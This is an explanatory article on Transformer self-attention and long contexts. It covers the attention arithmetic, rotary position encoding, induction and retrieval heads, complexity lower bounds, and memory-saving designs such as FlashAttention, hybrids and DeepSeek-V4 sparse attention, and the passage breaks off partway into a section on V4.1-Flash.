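# Self-attention, long contexts and the safety evaluation of long-context behaviour

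## How self-attention connects distant tokens

Self-attention is the central operation of the Transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every large language model in use today. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, usually words or parts of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. For each token, self-attention takes a weighted average of information from other tokens in the same text, with weights that depend largely on the tokens' content. A single self-attention step can connect a token to its neighbour or to a token a hundred thousand places back.

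*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a system for translating single sentences. Its English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, built by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the character sequences that most often occur side by side. Common words therefore get their own token, while rare words are split into pieces. Developers have since enlarged the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both input and output. Leading models now take hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A large window lets a long text fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will make good use of a sentence 200,000 tokens back, or that it will still behave as its developers intend at that length.

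### Why distance is a problem

In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet were on the table", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", not with "cabinet", the noun right next to it. A writer can put any number of words between the subject and the verb ("the keys to the old cabinet that my aunt bought in Lisbon were ..."), so if a model looks only at a fixed number of preceding words, the subject will be out of its reach in some sentences.

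Before 2017, the usual tool for such sentences was the recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size list of numbers called the hidden state. The state after token $t$ depends on the previous state and the token just read, written $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. For "keys" to affect "were", the hidden state has to preserve the fact that the subject is plural through four updates, one each for "to", "the", "old" and "cabinet".

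A mathematical survey, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), explains why this gets harder with distance. The state has a fixed size, so it has limited room for everything the network may need later. Distance also makes training harder. Training relies on a signal that measures how a small change in each parameter would change the network's error, and in a recurrent network this signal has to travel back through every intermediate step. Each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, 59% of the signal survives five steps and less than 0.003% survives a hundred. Each state also depends on the one before it, so the computer cannot process the tokens of a text in parallel, which makes training on long texts slow.

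Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested how well an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps and drops, matches verbs to their subjects. They cut off Wikipedia sentences before the verb and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. Where no other noun stood between subject and verb, errors hardly rose as the gap grew to 15 words. Errors rose much more when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet". The error rate was then 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four such nouns it reached 17.6%. The researchers also examined individual units of the network. One unit correctly tracked that the sentence had entered a subordinate clause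 but lost this information as the clause went on, while another kept it throughout.

Those figures come from a network trained on this one question. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, which is how language models learn, it made eight times as many errors. A state-of-the-art model of the time, with about a billion parameters, failed on 28.5% of sentences with a single misleading noun. However, the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that later LSTMs learned a good deal of long-distance agreement from word prediction alone. So recurrent networks could connect words separated by a dozen others, but they did so less reliably the more confusing the words in between were.

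### The calculation, step by step

Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation systems. Earlier systems had compressed the whole source sentence into one vector, but attention let the decoder take a weighted average over all the states from the source sentence. Vaswani and colleagues later built a model that used attention without recurrence.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of learned numbers (512 of them in the original base model). It then multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices, which gives every token three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The model uses the query and key only for comparison, matching one token's query against the keys of the others to decide how much weight to give each one. The value carries the information the model passes on.

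The comparison is a dot product. The model multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds up the results, so vectors that point the same way score high. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query. Then the softmax function turns the scores into weights: it raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1. These are the attention weights. Last, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation fits on one line:

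$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

As a small example that can be worked by hand, suppose a model has read "The keys to the old cabinet" and must predict the next word. The model predicts from the last token, so the relevant query is the one for "cabinet". We leave out the two articles to keep the sum short. The query and key vectors have four numbers each, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query is (2, 2, 0, 0). Each token's value is a single number, +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else.

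| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.92 | +1 |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | −1 |
| to | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| old | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 59.3, gives the weights, which sum to 1 before rounding. The output is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, which is close to the value for "plural" even though the singular noun is fewer words away. The calculation does not use the number of words in between. In a real model, the vectors are longer and no single number has such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same.

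The same table also shows how averaging can blur the information that attention is meant to retrieve. If the learned matrices had given "keys" and "cabinet" a score of 1 each, both would have received a weight of 0.37, the +1 and the −1 would have cancelled, and the output would have been zero. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the direct connection results in "reduced effective resolution". The weights also share a fixed total, so each additional token slightly reduces the weights of the others, an effect known as attention dilution.

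Self-attention divides the dot product of a query and a key by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep scores from growing with $d_k$, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, typical scores would be about 8 above or below zero, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single token. Small changes to the scores would then have almost no effect, and the network would stop learning from them. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size of a score back to around 1.

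One set of weights can express only one kind of relation at a time, so a Transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices. The original base model had eight heads per layer, each with vectors of 64 numbers, and joined their outputs into a vector of 512. Because each head is small, eight together take about as much computation as one full-size head. One head can link verbs to subjects while another links adjectives to nouns. Vaswani and colleagues found heads in their trained models that performed different tasks, many apparently related to the grammar of the sentence.

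A small feed-forward network follows the attention heads and processes each token's vector separately, so attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Each part of a layer adds its result to the vector it received. The original model stacked six such layers in each of its two halves. By the second layer, the vector for "cabinet" already contains some information from "keys" and "old", so later layers compare vectors that include information from surrounding tokens. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

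A causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. During training the model predicts every token of a text at once, which makes Transformers fast to train, but it would learn nothing if each prediction could use the token being predicted. The mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the softmax gives those tokens no weight. Information can therefore only flow forward, from "keys" to "cabinet" and not back. The 2017 translation system applied the mask only in the half that generated the translation, not in the half that processed the source sentence. Most of today's language models consist of the generating half alone, so the mask applies to all the text they process.

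### Putting word order back

The attention formula does not account for word order. Without a mask, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" supply the same keys and values, so each word would receive the same average in both. The causal mask adds a little information about order, because a token with three predecessors attends to a different set of tokens from one with thirty. Apart from that, as *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out, the sequence is lost, and designers have to supply positions separately.

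Vaswani and colleagues encoded position by adding to each embedding a pattern of sines and cosines that depends on the token's position. The most common method now is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). It changes the queries and keys just before the model compares them, and leaves the embeddings alone.

RoPE splits each query and each key into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position: at position $m$, by $m\theta$. Now, the dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and on the angle between them. If RoPE turns the query by $m\theta$ and the key by $n\theta$, the angle between them changes by $(n-m)\theta$, and the separate positions drop out. With $M_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause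 Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) writes this as

$$(M_m q_m)^\top (M_n k_n) = q_m^\top M_{n-m}\, k_n$$

In "The keys to the old cabinet", the word "keys" is four places before "cabinet". The rotation has the same effect on their attention score whether the phrase opens a document or starts at token 50,001. The rotation also adds almost no computation.

Different pairs turn at different speeds. With the usual setting, the fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by close to one ten-thousandth of a radian. The fast pairs help tell neighbouring tokens apart, but their angles start to repeat after six or seven tokens. The slow ones take around 60,000 tokens to complete a turn, and *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes them as carrying long-range position. This is why developers usually slow the rotations further to extend a model's context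 window.

Researchers disagree about why RoPE works as well as it does. Su and colleagues counted it as an advantage that the link between two tokens weakens with distance. A group at Google DeepMind, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), argued that this is unlikely to be the main reason. In Google's Gemma 7B model, they found that the fastest rotations served attention patterns based purely on position, while the model otherwise relied heavily on the slowest ones, which they suspect carry meaning. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a mild decay with distance, but over several layers the causal mask counteracts it by favouring the earliest tokens. RoPE also has to make scores change enough with rotation to distinguish adjacent positions, while keeping them stable enough to recognise the same content at any position.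 *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) proves that, for given tolerances, both are possible only up to a limited context length.

### How heads copy earlier text

Position information lets attention heads do more than average over the tokens in a text. The best-understood example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If "Anna Kowalska" appears on page one and "Anna" appears again on page nine, an induction head makes "Kowalska" more likely as the next word.

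Predicting "Kowalska" after a second "Anna" takes two layers. In the first, a head uses position to attend to the immediately preceding token, so the vector for "Kowalska" now includes the information that "Anna" came before it. In the second layer, the query from the new "Anna" matches the key containing that information, and the head copies "Kowalska" forward. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer could not do this because "Kowalska" and the second "Anna" initially share nothing that a query and a key could match on. The rule works for any pair of words, including a name that never appeared in the training data.

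Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by feeding a model a random string of tokens twice. At each token in the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of predicting it next. The researchers, at Anthropic, followed 34 Transformers through training and proposed that these heads account for most of in-context learning, meaning that models predict later tokens in a text more easily than early ones. They measured this by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed at the same point in training at which this measure abruptly improved, and removing the heads from small models took away much of the gain. They acknowledge that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.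 *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with another candidate, heads that carry a compact representation of the task.

While an induction head reacts to a repeated token, a retrieval head fetches the passage that answers a question, even from far back in the text (*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, 2026). Retrieval heads typically make up under 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026), yet disabling them sharply reduces a model's factual accuracy on long inputs, and disabling other heads does not. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* also describes an experiment in which Chiang and Yogatama (2025) blanked out parts of the vectors inside retrieval heads in three open models. Blanking the slowly rotating parts badly hurt question answering over long texts, but blanking the fast ones did not. This fits the DeepMind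 group's interpretation of the slow rotations. It also means that a model's recall of distant text may depend on a small part of the model.

### The path-length argument

Vaswani and colleagues defended their design by comparing types of layer. In the table below, which omits constant factors, $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each token's vector. A convolutional layer, the third main option in 2017, combines each token with its nearest neighbours in a window of width $k$.

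| Layer type | Computation per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k n d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |
| Self-attention over $r$ neighbours only | $r n d$ | constant | $n/r$ |

By this count, self-attention takes about 1.3 million operations for a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, while recurrence takes 13 million. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and beyond that self-attention takes more because its count grows with the square of $n$. In 2017, the task was translating single sentences, so self-attention also had the advantage of needing fewer operations.

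The last column shows path length, the number of steps a signal must take through the network to get from one token to another. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that a shorter path makes it easier for training to link two tokens, because there are fewer steps at which the learning signal can fade. The path from the first token to the last grows with the length of the text in a recurrent network, but is always a single step in self-attention.

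This argument is sound, but it only establishes what a network can learn. It does not show that training will produce the right queries and keys for a given link, or that a link learned on short texts will hold when attention weight is shared with thousands of other tokens.

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, tested the claim, again using subject-verb agreement. They trained English-to-German translation systems of all three types and gave them pairs of German sentences, one correct and one with the verb in the wrong number. A system passed if it assigned the correct sentence the higher probability. When more than ten words separated subject and verb, the Transformer got 97.1% right and the best recurrent system 96.3%, but at distances of 13 words or more the recurrent system did as well or better. When the researchers rebuilt the systems to differ as little as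 possible apart from the type of layer, the recurrent system scored 96.9% and the Transformer 96.6%.

The convolutional systems fit the theory even less well. Their paths are shorter than those of a recurrent network, yet the first version scored 84.9%, far behind both rivals. Widening its window raised the score to 91.3%. The Transformer's clearest lead was on another task, choosing the right translation for a word with several meanings, where it scored 90.3% from German to English against the recurrent system's 84.0%. Much of that lead also disappeared once the designs were matched.

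All these systems, including the recurrent ones, used attention between the source sentence and the translation, so even a recurrent system had a short route from the German verb back to the English subject. Without that attention, the recurrent systems would probably have done worse in the comparison. The distances were also very short by current standards. A good recurrent network does not yet have serious trouble at a dozen words, and we cannot infer from this test what happens at ten thousand.

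The number of attention heads also seems to affect how well a Transformer handles long-distance subject-verb agreement. In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) found a Transformer worse than an LSTM at this task. Some of its heads did point to the subject, but their accuracy fell steadily as the subject moved further away, even though the path was always one step long. Tang and colleagues got a similar deficit when they copied that study's settings, which included a much smaller network with only two heads. Long-distance accuracy was 71.9% with two heads, 73.8% with four and 75.3% with eight, against 77.7% for the recurrent network. They attribute this to nearby words drowning out distant ones when there are few heads. If they are right, the earlier result reflects a poor choice of settings rather than a weakness of Transformers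 in general. But the path was just as short with two heads as with eight, so the argument from path length is still weaker than it looked.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained an ordinary Transformer with 1.7 billion parameters on texts of about 4,000 tokens. They then gave it the test for induction heads, in which a string of random tokens is followed by the same string again. For every token in the second half, the answer is a fixed distance back and can be reached in one attention step. With 2,048 tokens in total, within its training length, the model did worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, giving the correct token about a twentieth of the probability on a geometric average. It failed even though it had more than a dozen induction heads on short strings.

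Godey and Artzi attribute much of the failure to the output end of the network. The final matrix maps a fairly short vector to some 49,000 vocabulary entries, and in the smaller model where they measured it, over 99% of the learning signal was lost passing back through that matrix. When they added a second output that points to an earlier position and copies the token there, the same architecture repeated the strings almost perfectly at every length they tried. Two checks support their explanation. Most of the benefit disappeared when they stopped the learning signal from flowing through the new output into the rest of the network, and models that predict single bytes, with only 257 possible outputs, gained nothing from the new output. Their models are small, and random strings are unlike anything a user would type, so a frontier model may well copy far better. But neither the length of the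 path nor the length of the training texts can explain this failure, and a specification sheet that lists only the architecture and the context window would not reveal it.

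## What long contexts cost, and how models cut the cost

A long context requires more computation when a model processes the prompt and more memory traffic when it generates the reply. During prefill, the model handles the whole prompt in one pass and compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. This takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons per attention head for a prompt of $n$ tokens, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the comparisons. During decoding, the model generates one token at a time. Each new token has only one query per head, but the model has to fetch the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the context.

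Developers have found many ways to reduce the computation and memory that long contexts require. Some give the same output as ordinary attention. Others save far more by limiting how much of the text each token can draw on, so the model's behaviour on very long texts depends partly on what the design leaves out.

### Two worked examples

Consider a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 14 billion operations per token at any length of text. Attention adds to this. For every earlier token, a layer spends about 2 × 4,096 operations on comparing the query with the key and as many again on adding the weighted value, or about 524,000 over all 32 layers. A token with 27,000 predecessors therefore needs as much computation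 for attention as for everything else. Tokens near the start have few predecessors, so over a whole prompt attention draws level only at twice that length. For $N$ parameters, $L$ layers and width $d$, the balance point is

$$n = \frac{N}{L\,d} = \frac{7\times10^9}{32\times 4{,}096} \approx 53{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

At a million tokens, attention takes about 19 times as much computation as the rest of this model. In larger models, the context usually has to be longer before attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 reaches that point at about 107,000 tokens.

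For decoding, memory matters more. A model would waste a great deal of work if it recomputed the keys and values of the whole text for every new token, so it stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Suppose a larger model has 60 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values (8 "key-value heads") of 128 numbers, and stores every number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One token then takes up

$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes per layer}$$

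where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. Over 60 layers this comes to about 246 kilobytes per token, and a million tokens need 246 gigabytes.

The processor has to read that entire cache for each token it writes. At 8 terabytes per second, reading 246 gigabytes takes 31 milliseconds, much longer than the arithmetic takes. The processor also reads the model's parameters for each token, but it reads them once for all the requests it handles together. Each user has a separate cache, so cache size limits how many long conversations a machine can handle at once.

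### What the lower bounds rule out

Probably no algorithm can compute the output of attention for every input without doing close to $n^2$ work. In *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that none can if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This unproven but widely used conjecture is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. With $v$ variables, one can always try all $2^v$ choices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm does substantially better once the formula's clauses may be long enough. This is a stronger claim than the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

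The proof uses attention to solve a matching problem that is hard if the hypothesis is true. The problem is to decide, given two sets of $n$ vectors made of zeros and ones, whether any vector from one set has a dot product of at least $t$ with a vector from the other. The proof takes one set as queries and the other as keys, and multiplies every score by $2\ln n$. After the exponential, a pair that reaches $t$ has at least $n^2$ times the weight of a pair that reaches only $t-1$. Even $n$ pairs that fall short then add up to at most $1/n$ of the weight of one pair that reaches $t$, so checking the $n$ outputs shows whether such a pair exists. An algorithm that computed those outputs in, say, $n^{1.9}$ steps would also solve the matching problem that fast, which contradicts the hypothesis.

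This argument covers attention without the final division by the total. Duman Keles and colleagues extend it to standard softmax attention, both for exact results and for approximations that stay within a fixed percentage of each output.

Replacing attention doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) proved a limit for certain tasks that applies to any method. They describe each document by a vector that records which words from a fixed list it contains. If the list is "court", "river", "engine" and "salt", a paragraph that mentions a river and salt becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). The similarity of two documents is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A second paragraph that also mentions a court, (1, 1, 0, 1), has a similarity of 0.82 to the first.

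Under the same hypothesis, Alman and Yu show that finding either the most similar or the least similar pair among $n$ documents takes close to $n^2$ steps, even if an approximately best pair is enough. The documents can be short, because the word list has to grow with their number but can grow far more slowly. They also construct a Transformer that decides whether any pair exceeds a given similarity, using a single attention unit with a small network before and after it.

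A model that runs in much less than quadratic time must therefore fail on some large collections of documents. It could make up for this by rereading the collection many times, but its total running time would then be quadratic again. Some practical tasks, such as checking a pile of essays for plagiarism, resemble the one in the theorem. But we can't tell from the theorem at what length the failures start or how common they are.

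Attention can be computed faster on some inputs. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, describe an earlier result by Alman and Song, who showed that for vectors of moderate dimension, attention takes close to linear time if all entries of the queries and keys are small. But small entries make the attention weights nearly equal, so this speedup applies when no token gets much more weight than the others.

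The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues also works for large entries, in roughly $n^{2-1/d}$ steps, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For $d = 128$ and a million tokens, this saves only about 10% compared with $n^2$ steps, before counting the logarithmic factors that the formula omits. The saving is much larger if the vectors vary in only a few directions. With four directions, the exponent falls to 1.75, and the algorithm takes about 30 times fewer steps than $n^2$. They also show that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm can do much better than $n^2$ if $d$ grows with $n$, even extremely slowly.

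All these lower bounds concern the worst case. The proofs use inputs that hide one match among many near misses, and ordinary text may be much easier. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues works because keys that score well below the best one contribute almost nothing to the average. If only a few hundred tokens matter to each query in typical text, and a fast procedure can find them, a model can skip the rest with little error. The lower bounds don't rule this out. But a design that relies on typical inputs has no guarantee on unusual ones. Duman Keles and colleagues warn that approximation errors may have dramatic effects when someone chooses the input to provoke them, as a person trying to get past a model's safeguards could.

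### Exact attention with less memory

FlashAttention, which Dao, Fu and colleagues published in 2022, changes how the chip computes attention without changing the formula. A graphics processor has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic units. A straightforward program computes the whole table of attention scores, writes it to main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads them again to combine the values. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the table for one head has 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry.

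FlashAttention loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory and finishes the work on each block there, so it never stores the full table. The softmax makes this awkward, because no weight is known until the program has added up the exponentials of all the scores. The solution is to keep three running quantities for each query: the highest score so far $m$, the total $\ell$ and the weighted sum of values $o$. When a new score $s$ with value $v$ arrives, the program updates them as follows:

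$$m' = \max(m, s), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + e^{s-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + e^{s-m'}v$$

If the new score is the highest yet, the factor $e^{m-m'}$ shrinks the earlier sums to match. After the last key, $o/\ell$ is the same weighted average as before, apart from rounding. The extra memory now grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$, and the program runs faster because it moves less data. FlashAttention still makes the same number of comparisons, so the amount of computation still grows with $n^2$.

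Developers shrink the cache used in decoding by letting heads share keys and values. In the original Transformer, every head had its own keys and values. With that design, the 7-billion-parameter model above, which has 32 heads of 128 numbers each, would store 16,384 bytes per layer and token, or 524 gigabytes for a million tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but use the same keys and values. Using eight shared sets instead of 32 cuts the cache to a quarter of its size, and using a single shared set, known as multi-query attention, cuts it to 1/32.

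Every token can still be attended to this way, but the heads in a group become somewhat less independent because their different queries are matched against the same keys. Storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 saves further memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely.

### Sliding windows and linear attention

Larger savings require limiting the information each token can use. The simplest limit is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Reading a prompt of $n$ tokens then takes about $nw$ comparisons instead of $n^2/2$, and the cache stops growing once the window is full. For a million-token prompt and a window of 1,024 tokens, this eliminates about 99.8% of the comparisons in each layer that uses it.

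Tokens older than the window can still have an indirect effect. In the layer below, a token at the edge of the window has already drawn on tokens further back, so with $L$ layers information can in principle travel about $Lw$ tokens. But it can be lost in the weighted average at each layer, much as it could be lost through repeated updates in a recurrent network.

Linear attention keeps the whole past but in compressed form. The exponential in the softmax is what forces the model to treat every pair of tokens separately. If we replace $e^x$ with the rough approximation $1 + x$ and leave out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the output for a query $q$ becomes

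$$\frac{\sum_j (1 + q\cdot k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_j (1 + q\cdot k_j)} = \frac{\sum_j v_j + q\cdot\sum_j k_j v_j}{n + q\cdot\sum_j k_j}$$

None of the sums on the right involves the query, so the model can keep them as running totals, update them with each new token's key and value, and then discard both. Reading takes time proportional to $n$, and each new token takes the same time to process after a million tokens as after ten.

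This can weaken a lookup by spreading the weight more evenly across words. In the previous section's worked example, "keys" had 92% of the weight and the output was 0.87, where +1 stood for "plural". With $1 + x$, the same scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 give weights in the proportion 5 : 2 : 1 : 1, so "keys" gets only 56% and the output falls to 0.33. Adding more terms of the series for $e^x$ brings the weights closer to their exact values. Duman Keles and colleagues prove that such approximations run in linear time, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of terms.

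Linear attention also has limited capacity. For a head whose keys and values each have 128 numbers, the main running total holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. The head can recover a stored value without interference only if its key is perpendicular to all the others, and at most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular in 128 dimensions. Newer variants, such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, use the space better by applying learned rules to fade or overwrite old entries, but they still have to select what to keep before processing any later question.

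Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained 8-billion-parameter models with different kinds of layer on the same data. Models without attention matched or beat the Transformer on many tasks but fell behind on tasks that involved copying from the text, such as looking up a number in a phone book placed in the prompt. Making 7% of the layers attention layers removed most of this disadvantage. The mixed model scored an average of 2.65 points higher than the Transformer on twelve standard tasks. After further training, it also kept up with the Transformer on most long inputs.

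### How many full-attention layers remain

Many developers now build hybrid models, which keep full attention in some layers and use cheaper ones elsewhere. Suppose that, in the 60-layer model with the 246-gigabyte cache, only every sixth layer keeps full attention and the rest use a window of 1,024 tokens. The ten full layers then need 41 gigabytes for a million tokens, and the other fifty together need only 0.2 gigabytes. Developers of open models chose very different proportions in 2025:

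| Model | Developer | Cheaper layers | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Window of 128 tokens | 1 in 2 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Linear | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | Linear | 1 in 4 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | Window of 1,024 tokens | 1 in 6 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | Linear | 1 in 8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | None | All |

A small share of full-attention layers may be enough because only a few heads in an ordinary Transformer, called retrieval heads, fetch distant text. But in a hybrid, these heads can exist only in the full-attention layers, so there are fewer places for them to form.

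The best evidence on these choices comes from ablations, experiments that change one part of a model and keep the rest as similar as possible. Google's researchers varied the share of full-attention layers in Gemma 3 and found that this had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. Moonshot trained Kimi Linear, a hybrid, and a full-attention model using the same training recipe, and reported that Kimi Linear did better, including on long inputs.

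MiniMax, by contrast, built MiniMax-01 as a hybrid but returned to full attention for M2 later the same year. Its engineers said that hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks in smaller experiments, but that larger hybrids were clearly weaker at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. Average prediction error is a poor guide to such weaknesses because most words depend mainly on nearby text, so a model can lose a rare but important link to much earlier text with hardly any change in the average. The favourable results from Google and Moonshot also come from developers testing their own designs.

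### Learned selection in DeepSeek-V4

With learned sparse attention, unlike with a window, the model selects which parts of the text to use for each token. The most detailed public description of such a design at a million tokens is the DeepSeek-V4 report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It has 61 layers, which alternate between two kinds of attention after the first two layers.

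DeepSeek calls one of them Compressed Sparse Attention. The layer first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. Learned weights determine how much each token contributes, and each entry also takes in something from the previous four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. A small scoring component, the "lightning indexer", then rates every entry for the current token:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(q_{t,h}\cdot K_s\right)$$

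Here $t$ is the current token, $s$ is the entry being rated and $h$ runs over the indexer's 64 heads. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the weight $w_{t,h}$ depends on the current token. The layer keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest ratings and applies ordinary softmax attention only to those. A million tokens make about 250,000 entries, so each token uses about 0.4% of them. Selection may also limit attention dilution, because the softmax covers fewer entries.

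The other kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become fewer than 8,000 entries. Each token attends to all of them, without a selection step. In both kinds of layer, each token also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the exact wording of recent text.

V4 therefore has no layer in which a token can attend to every earlier token separately. Its compute still grows quadratically with context length, because the indexer scores all 250,000 entries for each token. But the indexer uses short vectors and 4-bit arithmetic, so each comparison takes very little compute.

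DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. It also estimates that V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size of a common baseline's, which has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 16 bits. The worked example uses the same arrangement, so we can check this claim. With 61 layers, the baseline takes about 250 kilobytes per token.

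In V4, a compressed entry consists of 512 numbers that all heads use as both key and value. DeepSeek stores 64 of them in 16 bits each and the other 448 in 8 bits each, which takes 576 bytes. The indexer's key adds 64 bytes, for a total of 640. Each entry covers four tokens, so a sparse layer needs 160 bytes per token, and the model's approximately 30 sparse layers together need about 4.8 kilobytes. The heavily compressed layers add less than 0.2 kilobytes. The total is close to 5 kilobytes per token, or 2% of 250 kilobytes, so the cache for a million tokens shrinks from about 250 gigabytes to 5.

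The two kinds of layer can lose information in different ways. A sparse layer may score an important entry too low to select it. The current token then gets nothing from that entry, however clearly the passage is worded, though a later token may still select it. A heavily compressed layer always includes every part of the text, but it summarizes each block of 128 tokens in 512 numbers. Such a summary may well preserve the topic of a paragraph but lose the digits of an account number or the "not" in an instruction.

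DeepSeek's tests of V4 only partly show how often this happens. On MRCR, a benchmark that requires a model to find a particular earlier passage among similar ones, V4's performance was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models also differ in size, data and training, so the scores can't isolate the effect of attention design. The same V4-Pro model scored only 44.7 when it had to answer without reasoning first, so much of the result at this length depends on how a model uses the information its attention layers make available.

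An earlier DeepSeek release is a better test of the selection step alone. In September 2025, the company used further training to convert a full-attention model, V3.1-Terminus, into a sparse one, V3.2-Exp, and matched the rest of the training as closely as it could. The two models scored about the same on most benchmarks. This is good evidence that selection does little harm on typical tasks, but most of the benchmark tasks were far shorter than a million tokens, and V3.2-Exp did not merge tokens, which V4 does.

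### Sharing one cache across layers in V4.1-Flash

Agents, which work on a task over many steps and call tools such as a web browser or a command line, repeatedly send the same growing text back to the model. A provider can avoid reprocessing this text by saving the cache to disk, but the cache then takes up disk space. DeepSeek (2026) designed V4.1-Flash, which it put into service in September 2026, mainly to shrink this stored cache.

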